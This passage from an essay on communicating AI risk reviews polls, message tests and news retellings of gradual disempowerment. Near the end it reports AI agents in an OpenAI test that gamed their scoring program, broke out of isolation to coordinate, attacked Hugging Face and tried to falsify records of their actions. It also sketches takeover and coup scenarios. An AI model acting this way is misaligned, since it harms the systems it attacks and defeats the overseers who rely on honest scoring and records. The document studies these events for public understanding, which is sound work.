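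The danger felt closer in both experiments, by almost the same amount, but attitudes changed substantially only in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Attitudes shifted by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with the expert's story, among participants who knew little about science funding, but hardly moved among the others.

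This is fairly encouraging for the gradual failure story, which few people have heard. Gilbert's account, which is less encouraging, would also predict the difference, because the satellite scenario has an attacker and an abrupt failure, while the cuts to science funding do their damage slowly through an institution. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and the researchers also measured attitudes differently in each.

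Participants' comments suggest an opportunity and two dangers. Many who wrote about satellites said they had discovered how much they relied on them, for card payments among other things. A gradual failure story also depends on people noticing such hidden dependence. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but gave others a specific claim to reject. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. One wrote of focusing on "science funding in my own life" more than on science funding overall. Someone who imagines fighting an insurer's software over a claim may likewise want a better appeals process and never think about who will govern in 30 years.

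People answered the questions immediately after writing for six or seven minutes, and the researchers did not measure what they did later. The writing also took far more effort than people would give an advertisement. A remote policy problem can feel close under these favourable conditions, but that feeling did not reliably change what people wanted done.

### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

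If the gradual failure story lacks urgency, a campaigner may not fix that by returning to the sudden one or ending with human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

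Of all voters, 27 percent expected extinction, and 25 percent expected it but did not put AI among their top two political priorities. The remaining 2 percent or so expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. They make up roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on where people ranked AI.

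The headline overstates the result by saying that these voters don't care. Someone can worry about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first, and the question let people choose only two issues. The poll also didn't establish how people imagined extinction happening, so it can't show whether a takeover story would concern them more or less than a slow one. It does show that an extreme ending is not enough to make an issue salient.

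Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, for example, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to the public. The poll predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning in September, so opinion may have changed since.

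An older experiment found a similar gap between fear and political support. Johanna, who ran it for a master's degree at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. After reading it, 9 percent called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent in the control group.

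Readers of each of the three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency to regulate AI, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, proposed in 2023. Readers also found it less credible, which seems to have reduced its effect. Support for regulation depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work.

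Johanna advises caution about these results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the pattern. The experiment also took place when far fewer people had any experience of AI. Still, the results fit the research on fear appeals, in which people respond better when they see a way to reduce the danger.

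### A memo that worried investors

In February 2026 a story about AI with no robots, villain or takeover may have helped cause a fall in share prices. On Sunday 22 February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a financial memo dated June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

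Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the essay's scenario. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. People who used to earn high salaries cut their spending and fall behind on their mortgages. Software companies default on their debts because their customers can build the same programs themselves. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and hardly reaches consumers.

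The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Many people blamed the memo. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Historians including Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so the comparison is also a reason to look closely at what happened in February.

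Several other things had unsettled investors. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* quoted an analyst who thought AI was the main cause of the fall and tariffs a lesser one, but it did not mention Citrini. IBM's shares fell the most, losing 13 percent in their worst day since 2000. Anthropic had announced that day that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. That announcement probably explains IBM's fall better than the memo does.

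The best evidence that the memo mattered is the fall in shares of companies it named. Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* reports that DoorDash and American Express fell by at least 6 percent, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa by 4 percent or more. The memo had described AI agents that avoid card fees and new apps that displace food delivery companies. COBOL has little to do with food delivery, and a general fear of tariffs would not obviously affect these firms more than others. But shares in many industries had already been falling for weeks on worries about AI, and the writer Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies the same day. The memo was probably one cause among several, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

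A fall in share prices also doesn't show that investors believed the story. A trader who thought it was nonsense might still sell because others were likely to. Professional investors can also have good reason to react to a small change in the chance of a large loss, but most voters aren't in the habit of doing so.

Critics soon attacked the economics. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. He also argued that a rush to automate would increase demand for computing power, and firms would stop replacing people once computing cost more than their wages. Flight's argument, as Lichtenberg describes it, is much like Petr Jedlička's complaint that gradual accounts of AI risk leave out the forces that would slow the process down.

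The memo is a counterexample to the idea that a story needs a villain to alarm people. Its companies behave much like those in a gradual failure story, each doing what makes sense while the overall result gets worse. But its events take about two years rather than decades, and it has a date. The harms its readers would face are unemployment and financial losses, which countries have recovered from before, and it does not claim that people permanently lose control of their future.

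It also reached readers who could act on it at once. An investor worried about Mastercard on Sunday evening could sell the shares on Monday morning. A voter who worries that governments will eventually stop needing their citizens can't act as quickly, and may have to wait years for an election in which any candidate mentions it.

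## When the slow story is heard as an ordinary complaint about technology

The Citrini memo alarmed investors partly because they already knew what unemployment and falling profits would do to them. A gradual failure story starts with similar harms, but it also claims that people will eventually be unable to fix them. Someone can remember every early step and still miss that claim.

### How listeners lose the claim of permanence

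Imagine that a woman hears the story about insurers and ministries on the radio and tells her husband it was about AI taking office jobs and never being able to get a human being on the phone. He agrees that this is awful and starts complaining about his bank. Her summary was accurate, but it left out the part where voters elect a government to take the decisions back and the government fails. Without that part, the story is a complaint about automated customer service.

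Her mistake is easy to make. The early steps in the story are already in the news, and people know what they want done about them. But the permanent loss of control comes near the end, and no one she knows has experienced it.

Her memory may also favour the parts that touch her own life, because people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use this effect to explain why warnings about extinction don't engage the public, and they recommend everyday subjects instead. But the same effect could weaken a gradual story, since a listener who has had a claim refused may remember the insurer long after forgetting why the ministers could not switch anything off.

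Retelling makes the loss worse. Suppose that people who pass the story on repeat the part about jobs 95 percent of the time and the part about permanence 60 percent of the time, if they heard it. After three retellings, 86 percent of versions still mention jobs and only 22 percent mention permanence. These rates are invented, but many people do learn about research at third or fourth hand, for example when a friend shares an article based on another article.

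The word "disempowerment" can add to the confusion. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* uses it for harm to individual chatbot users, and describes a search for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. In one example, a person in a troubled relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. The AI agrees too readily and drafts a confrontational message, which the person sends and later regrets. This is a real harm, but the person can apologise soon afterwards. A reader who looks up the word after hearing about gradual disempowerment could easily conclude that both ideas concern people who rely too much on chatbots.

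### From CBS News to Futurism in a day

On 19 October 2026 CBS News published an article by reporter Shaun Raviv on gradual disempowerment. In the headline, CBS News called it the AI doom scenario that "may be the hardest to stop". Raviv began with the AI assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing. The next day Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, retold the idea for the technology site Futurism.

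Landymore kept much of the original argument. The retelling includes Jan Kulveit's point that the process "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or powergrab by AI systems", and his explanation that people adopt AI because it seems valuable to the economy, culture and the state. Landymore writes that the threat goes beyond lost jobs to human agency, and describes companies that keep their workers being driven out of business by automated ones. Landymore also quotes Jay Chooi, one of the experts CBS interviewed, who runs a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace. Chooi says a solution would take "a whole-of-society approach".

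But most of the examples concern individuals and their habits. The article opens with students who have ChatGPT do their homework. As signs that people have already noticed the problem, Landymore mentions that they mockingly call acquaintances who ask AI to plan everything "meat proxies", and that an AI-planned hike left people stranded on a notoriously dangerous mountain. Landymore then introduces the competition between companies as "a more extreme imagining" of the scenario, and adds that the scenario needn't be so drastic to be harmful. The article then discusses "cognitive surrender", in which people, especially students, let an AI tool replace their own thinking.

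Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is a large part of why people can't simply stop. If a writer treats it as an optional extreme, the story describes only a bad habit. Landymore's explanation of the term also leaves out governments' dependence on their citizens, so it doesn't explain why people who had lost control could not regain it. In the original, sensible people in firms and ministries together produce a result that none of them wants. The retelling instead blames thoughtless users for giving up their judgement, which makes the obvious remedy for users to do their own work.

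The headline distorts the idea in the opposite direction, because "Controlled by AI" suggests a machine directing people, which is close to the power grab that Kulveit said was unnecessary. Someone who read only the headline might expect a takeover story, and those who read on might think the article is a complaint about students.

Cognitive surrender is part of the argument. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are, their abilities weaken as a result, and resistance becomes even harder. A student who never learns to write a legal argument may later be unable, as a citizen, to check an automated court. One more sentence could have connected the homework example to the permanent loss of control.

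Other journalists kept more of the original. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), dated the same day as the Futurism article, begins with the danger that competition could weaken workers' bargaining power and citizens' influence. It also says that the paper describes a possible future, not a measured outcome. Its listed reading time is two minutes and the Futurism article's is three, so a lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* also kept the point that preventing hostile AI would not be enough, because people would still have to keep social institutions guided by human values. These few articles can't show how often the press loses the claim of permanence, but they do show that a short news story can keep the argument about institutions.

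### When a co-author tells the story

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others and has since explained it to wider audiences. In a 2025 essay for The Guardian, he predicted that readers would hear of friends losing their jobs, companies would freeze hiring while waiting for next year's better AI, and people who still had jobs would spend more and more of their time accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarizes the essay and quotes these predictions.

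All three predictions are ordinary technology harms. The institute, where the author, Duvenaud, holds a chair, also says that people's agency and their place in shaping the world are at risk, so its summary keeps the scale of the warning. But even this friendly summary leaves out why people could not recover their influence later.

Duvenaud had much more time in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He says the central reason is that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He then explains why people might be unable to reverse the process even with loyal AI advisers. Everyone may see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments would also have little reason to let citizens use AI that could organise a really effective protest. Officials might keep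 the full versions and leave everyone else with what he calls "hobbled civilian versions".

He also thinks people will probably lose influence slowly for a while, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then lose the rest quickly in a coup or something similar. The paper's point was that the slow process could be enough without a fast ending.

Even in this long conversation, the first step leads straight into an argument about jobs. Duvenaud reports that many people "get off the bus" there because they suspect him of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He accepts that there is always more useful work to do, but answers that employing people may become more trouble than it is worth, just as a company wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. An audience could spend an hour on this dispute without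 hearing the part of the story about the state.

His example of economic forces that already push people towards results nobody wants has the same drawback. He uses clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is poor, but producers who make something better lose viewers. The example explains the incentive problem well. However, critics of social media have complained about exactly this for years, so a listener may remember the clickbait rather than the incentive.

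The parts of the interview that nobody could mistake for an ordinary complaint about technology are also the strangest. Duvenaud imagines governments and corporations coming to regard humans as "meddlesome parasites". People might think it irresponsible to keep a "legacy human" alive with resources that could support millions of virtual beings, and campaigning for policies that favour humans might become illegal in practice. A columnist who wanted to ridicule the story would start with these passages. But if a writer cuts them to make the story sound reasonable, the audience loses the clearest sign that it isn't an ordinary complaint.

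### What people heard on the doorstep

In 2026 a volunteer canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary, and found voters surprisingly willing to talk about AI. The volunteer had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020 and had never seen an issue hold people's attention so well. The volunteer told voters that people could lose control of AI, that the companies building it don't know how it works, and that those companies are moving too fast. The volunteer did not ask anyone to rank extinction above unemployment.

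One reader of the volunteer's online account doubted that the voters had understood the pitch. The reader argued that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it. Ordinary people don't control these institutions, so they take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over them. An AI taking over the world is, in the reader's view, such an odd idea that few people would think of it unless they were talking about a film.

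The discussion also included a comparison with UFO enthusiasts. Astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" because people keep believing in alien spaceships, but the enthusiasts hear about this worry and conclude that astronomers believe in the spaceships too.

Although the voters' interpretation would be wrong for a takeover story, it is partly right for the volunteer's gradual one, because people would lose influence over firms and governments. But someone who resents a company's power over AI assumes that a person there is in charge, and that a new owner or a stricter government could do better. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the next government would face the same pressure to automate and would need its citizens just as little.

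A second report suggests that people can easily miss part of a message. Three friends surveyed 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them on doorsteps and the rest mostly in parks. Of the 96 who had an opinion, only two wanted companies to develop superhuman AI under current regulations or as fast as possible. The interviewers also asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Some who had just said they hated AI answered "much less likely". The interviewers concluded that these people had heard "more powerful AI" but missed the word "limits". An earlier wording used "controls" instead, and at least one person thought the politicians wanted to control the AI themselves.

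This evidence is all anecdotal. Campaigners and their friends interviewed voters in one corner of the United States, and nobody recorded what the voters thought "loss of control" meant. The reader who offered an interpretation cited no interviews to support it, and another participant in the discussion had found that people ask both whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will become Skynet. Still, if people can miss one word in a single survey question, it would not be surprising if they missed one claim in a ten-minute story.

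### AI as part of a wider grievance

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31 percent were confident that it would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average about its negative effects, while optimists were more often men and better off.

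The researchers connect this pattern with separate findings that poorer people trust institutions less and are more likely to feel that the system works against them. They conclude that most people see AI as one part of a "complex of social, technological, and economic factors" that makes life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in its own right.

This is an interpretation, since a link between income and worry about AI could have other causes, such as the kinds of jobs poorer people do. If it is right, listeners who already think the system serves the rich will readily believe a gradual failure story in which AI makes it worse. But they may take the story to be about unfairness, which taxes and elections can in principle correct, and miss its ending, in which taxes and elections no longer work.

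This confusion also makes polls about "losing control" hard to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60 percent of people in various polls worry about such scenarios, and that this share has held steady. That is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in concern that *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports from a Seismic survey. Differences in wording might explain the disagreement, and respondents may have had different kinds of loss of control in mind.

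### Checking whether the message survived

A listener's reaction is a poor guide to what they understood. The couple at dinner were both concerned about AI, and both would probably have signed a petition. A better check is to ask a listener what the speaker thinks will happen, and see whether the answer includes an end point, a reason people could not reverse it, and a remedy that fits.

| What to ask | An answer that keeps the claim | An answer that has lost it |
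|---|---|---|
| Where does this end? | People can no longer change how institutions treat them | Many people are out of work and rely on chatbots |
| Why couldn't people change it back? | Nobody needs their labour, taxes or consent, so they have nothing to bargain with | Companies are greedy, or people have become lazy |
| What should anyone do now? | Keep people able to take over important decisions, and agree on limits between countries | Offer retraining, ban AI homework, make appeals easier |

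The second answer is the most revealing. Greed may well be one cause of the process, but governments have restrained greedy companies before, so greed doesn't explain why they would fail this time. Landymore's "empty vessels" are an end point of a sort, but the explanation of the term wouldn't help a reader answer the second question, and neither would the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary. Someone who had listened to the 80,000 Hours interview could answer it in several ways.

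A remedy can fit the slow story even if the speaker prefers a different one, and the paper's own co-authors emphasise different remedies. In the Guardian essay, Duvenaud proposed tracking AI's influence, regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole. David Krueger, another co-author, wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and has suggested that the most robust approach would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Any of these measures, if it worked, would help people remain able to change course. A ban on using AI for homework would do very little towards that unless it were part of a wider effort to preserve human skills.

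The check measures understanding, which is easy to confuse with agreement. In November 2026 the Anthropic safety researcher Tao Lin said that almost everyone on Earth would very likely become unemployable. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, replied that AI would change work as spreadsheets did, removing some jobs and creating others. Werdmuller described an employer's choice to replace a worker because AI is good enough and cheap enough as "an entirely human decision".

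Werdmuller understood the claim. He put it among ordinary technology harms because he thinks it belongs there, and telling him the story again more clearly would not change his mind. The disagreement is about whether an employer can really choose not to automate when its competitors already have. A campaigner who treats every such critic as confused will never argue that point.

### A bridge to regulation or a distraction

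Some campaigners would be content for people to hear the slow story as an ordinary complaint about technology. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who become active over jobs or their children's safety will push AI up the political agenda, and that this will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. They report that their own test of messages on Americans supports starting with such subjects. They also point out that hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI regulation" after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. The deaths seem to have prompted an interest in regulation that the warnings had not, though a search isn't a political demand and many of those people may have wanted rules only for chatbots.

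The canvasser made a similar case for alliances, arguing that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers don't have to agree about aliens to work together, as long as both want better telescopes.

This argument is stronger for gradual stories than for sudden ones. If a union makes an insurer keep human claims handlers to save their jobs, the insurer also keeps people who know how to do the work and continues to depend on them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that dependence protects people whatever the union's motives. The same agreement would do little to stop an AI that was planning to seize power.

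A message about everyday technology concerns may interest more people than one about permanent loss of control, yet leave fewer people understanding that larger danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the everyday message interests 30 people in 100, while the message about loss of control interests only 8, of whom 4 understand it. The everyday message does better only if more than 4 of its 30 people, or about 13 percent, later understand the larger danger. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

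Other campaigners fear that ordinary concerns will lead to laws that miss the danger. The canvasser favours alliances, but cited bans on medical advice from chatbots as an example of a priority unrelated to existential risk. Such a law may be worth having for other reasons, but politicians who have passed it can say they have dealt with AI.

People who hear the story as a warning about unemployment may reasonably ask the government to pay everyone a basic income, a popular remedy that could make the permanent loss more likely. It carries the risk of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud adds that if the payment were people's only income, they could get ahead only by campaigning for their own group to receive a larger share. He expects that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, making politics so unstable that governments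 would have a reason to shut citizens out of it. The argument is speculative, and a basic income might still be better than poverty, but it would not remedy the loss the story describes.

A coalition that agrees only on the early steps may also split. The canvasser expected this if a movement to stop AI became a serious political force, because a full stop would now cause a recession, and people worried about their jobs would then oppose the stop that people worried about extinction wanted. The coalition could also split if automated firms paid off their workers as generously as they do in Critch's production web. Workers who had joined to protect their incomes would then have no reason to continue, just as humans were losing control.

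Other critics fear the opposite, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026) made this complaint in The Intercept in September, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and named data centres and AI weapons as neglected subjects. If this were true, campaigners would have to choose between the two kinds of warning.

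Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they were still concerned about present harms, and more so than about catastrophe. The results appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025.

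This is good evidence that a warning about catastrophe doesn't make individual readers stop caring about biased decisions or lost jobs, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time and may drop one subject when they take up another.

Hoes and Gilardi's study also leaves open the reverse question of whether a gradual failure story could crowd out concern about permanent loss by giving people so many present harms to think about. To find out, researchers would have to show people a story that contains both and see whether they still notice the larger claim. The study used headlines that kept the two apart, so participants never had to work out whether a story about lost jobs was also about the end of human control. People may be able to tell two dangers apart when someone has labelled them, but still notice only the familiar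 one when it leads slowly into the other.

Misclassification therefore harms some campaigns more than others. If a campaign wants a law that requires human review of insurance claims, a supporter who took the story for a complaint about call centres is as useful as one who understood all of it. But an international limit on what firms may delegate to AI would make goods and services more expensive for decades, and people who never heard why the loss would be permanent have little reason to keep paying the higher prices.

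## What message tests have found, and how to run a better one

Researchers can measure whether people laugh at a gradual failure story, feel urgency about it, or mistake it for an ordinary complaint about technology. Since 2024, several groups have shown Americans messages about AI risk and recorded their reactions. The results mainly help in judging parts of a story, such as lost jobs or misbehaving AI agents, because nobody seems to have tested a gradual story against a sudden one.

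### Arguments that raised people's estimates of the risk

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the main poll, each of 500 participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the eleven arguments gave a reason to worry about AI. The eleventh, a control, said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but participants saw it introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

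In the main poll, 65 percent of people gave the same estimate twice, 20 percent raised theirs and 15 percent lowered theirs. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time.

The three arguments that raised estimates most were about human activities getting out of hand: people who gained much more power might choose a future that others would find catastrophic, AI would speed up the development of dangerous technologies, and events might move too fast for people to control. Arguments about harmful new agents came next, including a comparison of AI to a second, cleverer species.

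Gradual failure stories are also about ordinary human activities, but the argument most like one did only moderately well. In AI Impacts' version, AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions to it and lose control of the future. The argument most like Critch's production web, about competition between many actors, was among the weakest. It consisted only of the claims that competition can produce results nobody wants and that AI will make competition more intense. It didn't describe anything happening to anyone, so it is a poor guide to how people would react to a full story about competing firms.

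The ranking is also unreliable because only about 45 people read each argument. If 20 percent of them raise their estimates, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Campaigners often rely on ratings of how compelling a message is, but these ratings differed little between an argument about catastrophe and one about music. The music argument was third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero.

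Small details of the polls made a large difference. Of 40 people who saw an argument with counterarguments listed below it, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. People also gave lower estimates when they answered by pressing buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem normal. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the risk at up to 5 percent. The participants' first estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent. One reader suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If so, a campaigner who quotes an expert's 5 percent may reassure someone who had guessed 20 percent.

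Messages look much more persuasive when researchers ask people whether their minds changed. In a pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. The material was different from AI Impacts' short arguments and may have been better, but people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

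### A sudden story for a willing audience

A live talk produced a clearer change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the Sable story. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

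About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

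This audience was unusually receptive. Before the talk, 93 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. They also answered the same questions about an hour apart, before and after a speaker argued for a high number, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree. The result shows that an hour of explanation and argument can move interested newcomers, at least immediately afterward. It doesn't show that a sudden story works better than a gradual one, because no second audience heard a different talk.

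Another problem with the Harvard survey and the AI Impacts polls is that both put extinction and disempowerment in the same question. Someone who answered 30 percent might have imagined a massacre, or a comfortable life under governments that no longer listened to anyone, so we can't tell from the answers which kind of danger people had come to believe in.

A test can also show that a text made people think worse of AI without showing whether it changed their beliefs about losing control. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 people for their views before and after giving them a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. People's views of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if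 the packet had changed those views than if it had not. People also lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured neither a change nor the lack of one in beliefs about whether humans would lose control of AI.

These readers had passed a comprehension test, so they had presumably paid attention. However, this result compares their answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of people in the study who read other articles, and the questions about control differed between surveys. In the main part of the experiment, which did compare groups, 718 other people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as a thing that thinks and decides, or in plainer ones. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style, which is a reason to test different stories before different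 wordings of the same story.

### Messages people picked over others

In the largest recent test, on 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose between short messages. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

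They used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. With 1,063 participants, that made 63,780 message views, or about 3,540 per message. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide the result by its views. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 / 3,540, or about 0.20.

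This method works well for separating messages that people like about equally. Someone who would rate all 18 messages 4 out of 5 still has to choose among them, and people find it easier to pick from four than to rank a long list.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest average. In the detailed results, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it was the weakest in every demographic group.

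The ranking does not show how much any message would change what people do. One message will rank first even if all of them are persuasive or none is. Participants also judged the messages rather than acting on them. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead people to take a course instead of signing a petition.

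Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The messages on existential risk could have had a similar problem. People saw each message thousands of times, which makes its own score precise but doesn't show how other messages on the same theme would have done.

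The results suggest that a short warning about extinction attracts less attention than one about work or children, which gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' preference for campaigns about near-term harms. But the test didn't include gradual loss of control as a theme. A gradual failure story can begin with jobs, the most popular theme, and end in an existential catastrophe, the least popular. The test can't show whether people drawn in by the part about jobs would stay interested through the catastrophe.

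### When a real break-in replaced a prediction

In the summer of 2026 the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to future catastrophes and finished with proposals for regulation.

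According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first groups, in late July, did not find the catastrophes plausible enough. The script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that earlier groups had treated as conjecture now seemed real.

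The fullest independent account of the incident, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, after the last group had met. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, wrote it with a researcher from another organisation. In early July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and some had accidentally received impossible tasks. Agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Within days about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

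Much of this traffic was about how to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check those records. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to often unreliable AI systems.

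The incident resembles the sudden story in that AI systems acted together against the wishes of the people in charge. But the agents attacked because they were pursuing a passing score, which is closer to Christiano's account of proxies. A writer could therefore also use the incident in a gradual story to help explain why a system might pursue a numerical target, though it is no evidence that governments will stop needing their citizens.

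Engagious also found that the claim "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in July, because people who used AI did not think it was true of them. They did worry about AI's effects on children. In August the script instead called AI dehumanizing, and that claim scored much better, especially with liberals. A gradual story about people losing their skills could meet the same resistance from listeners who are sure they have kept theirs. People in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may not need anyone to believe in a permanent loss of control.

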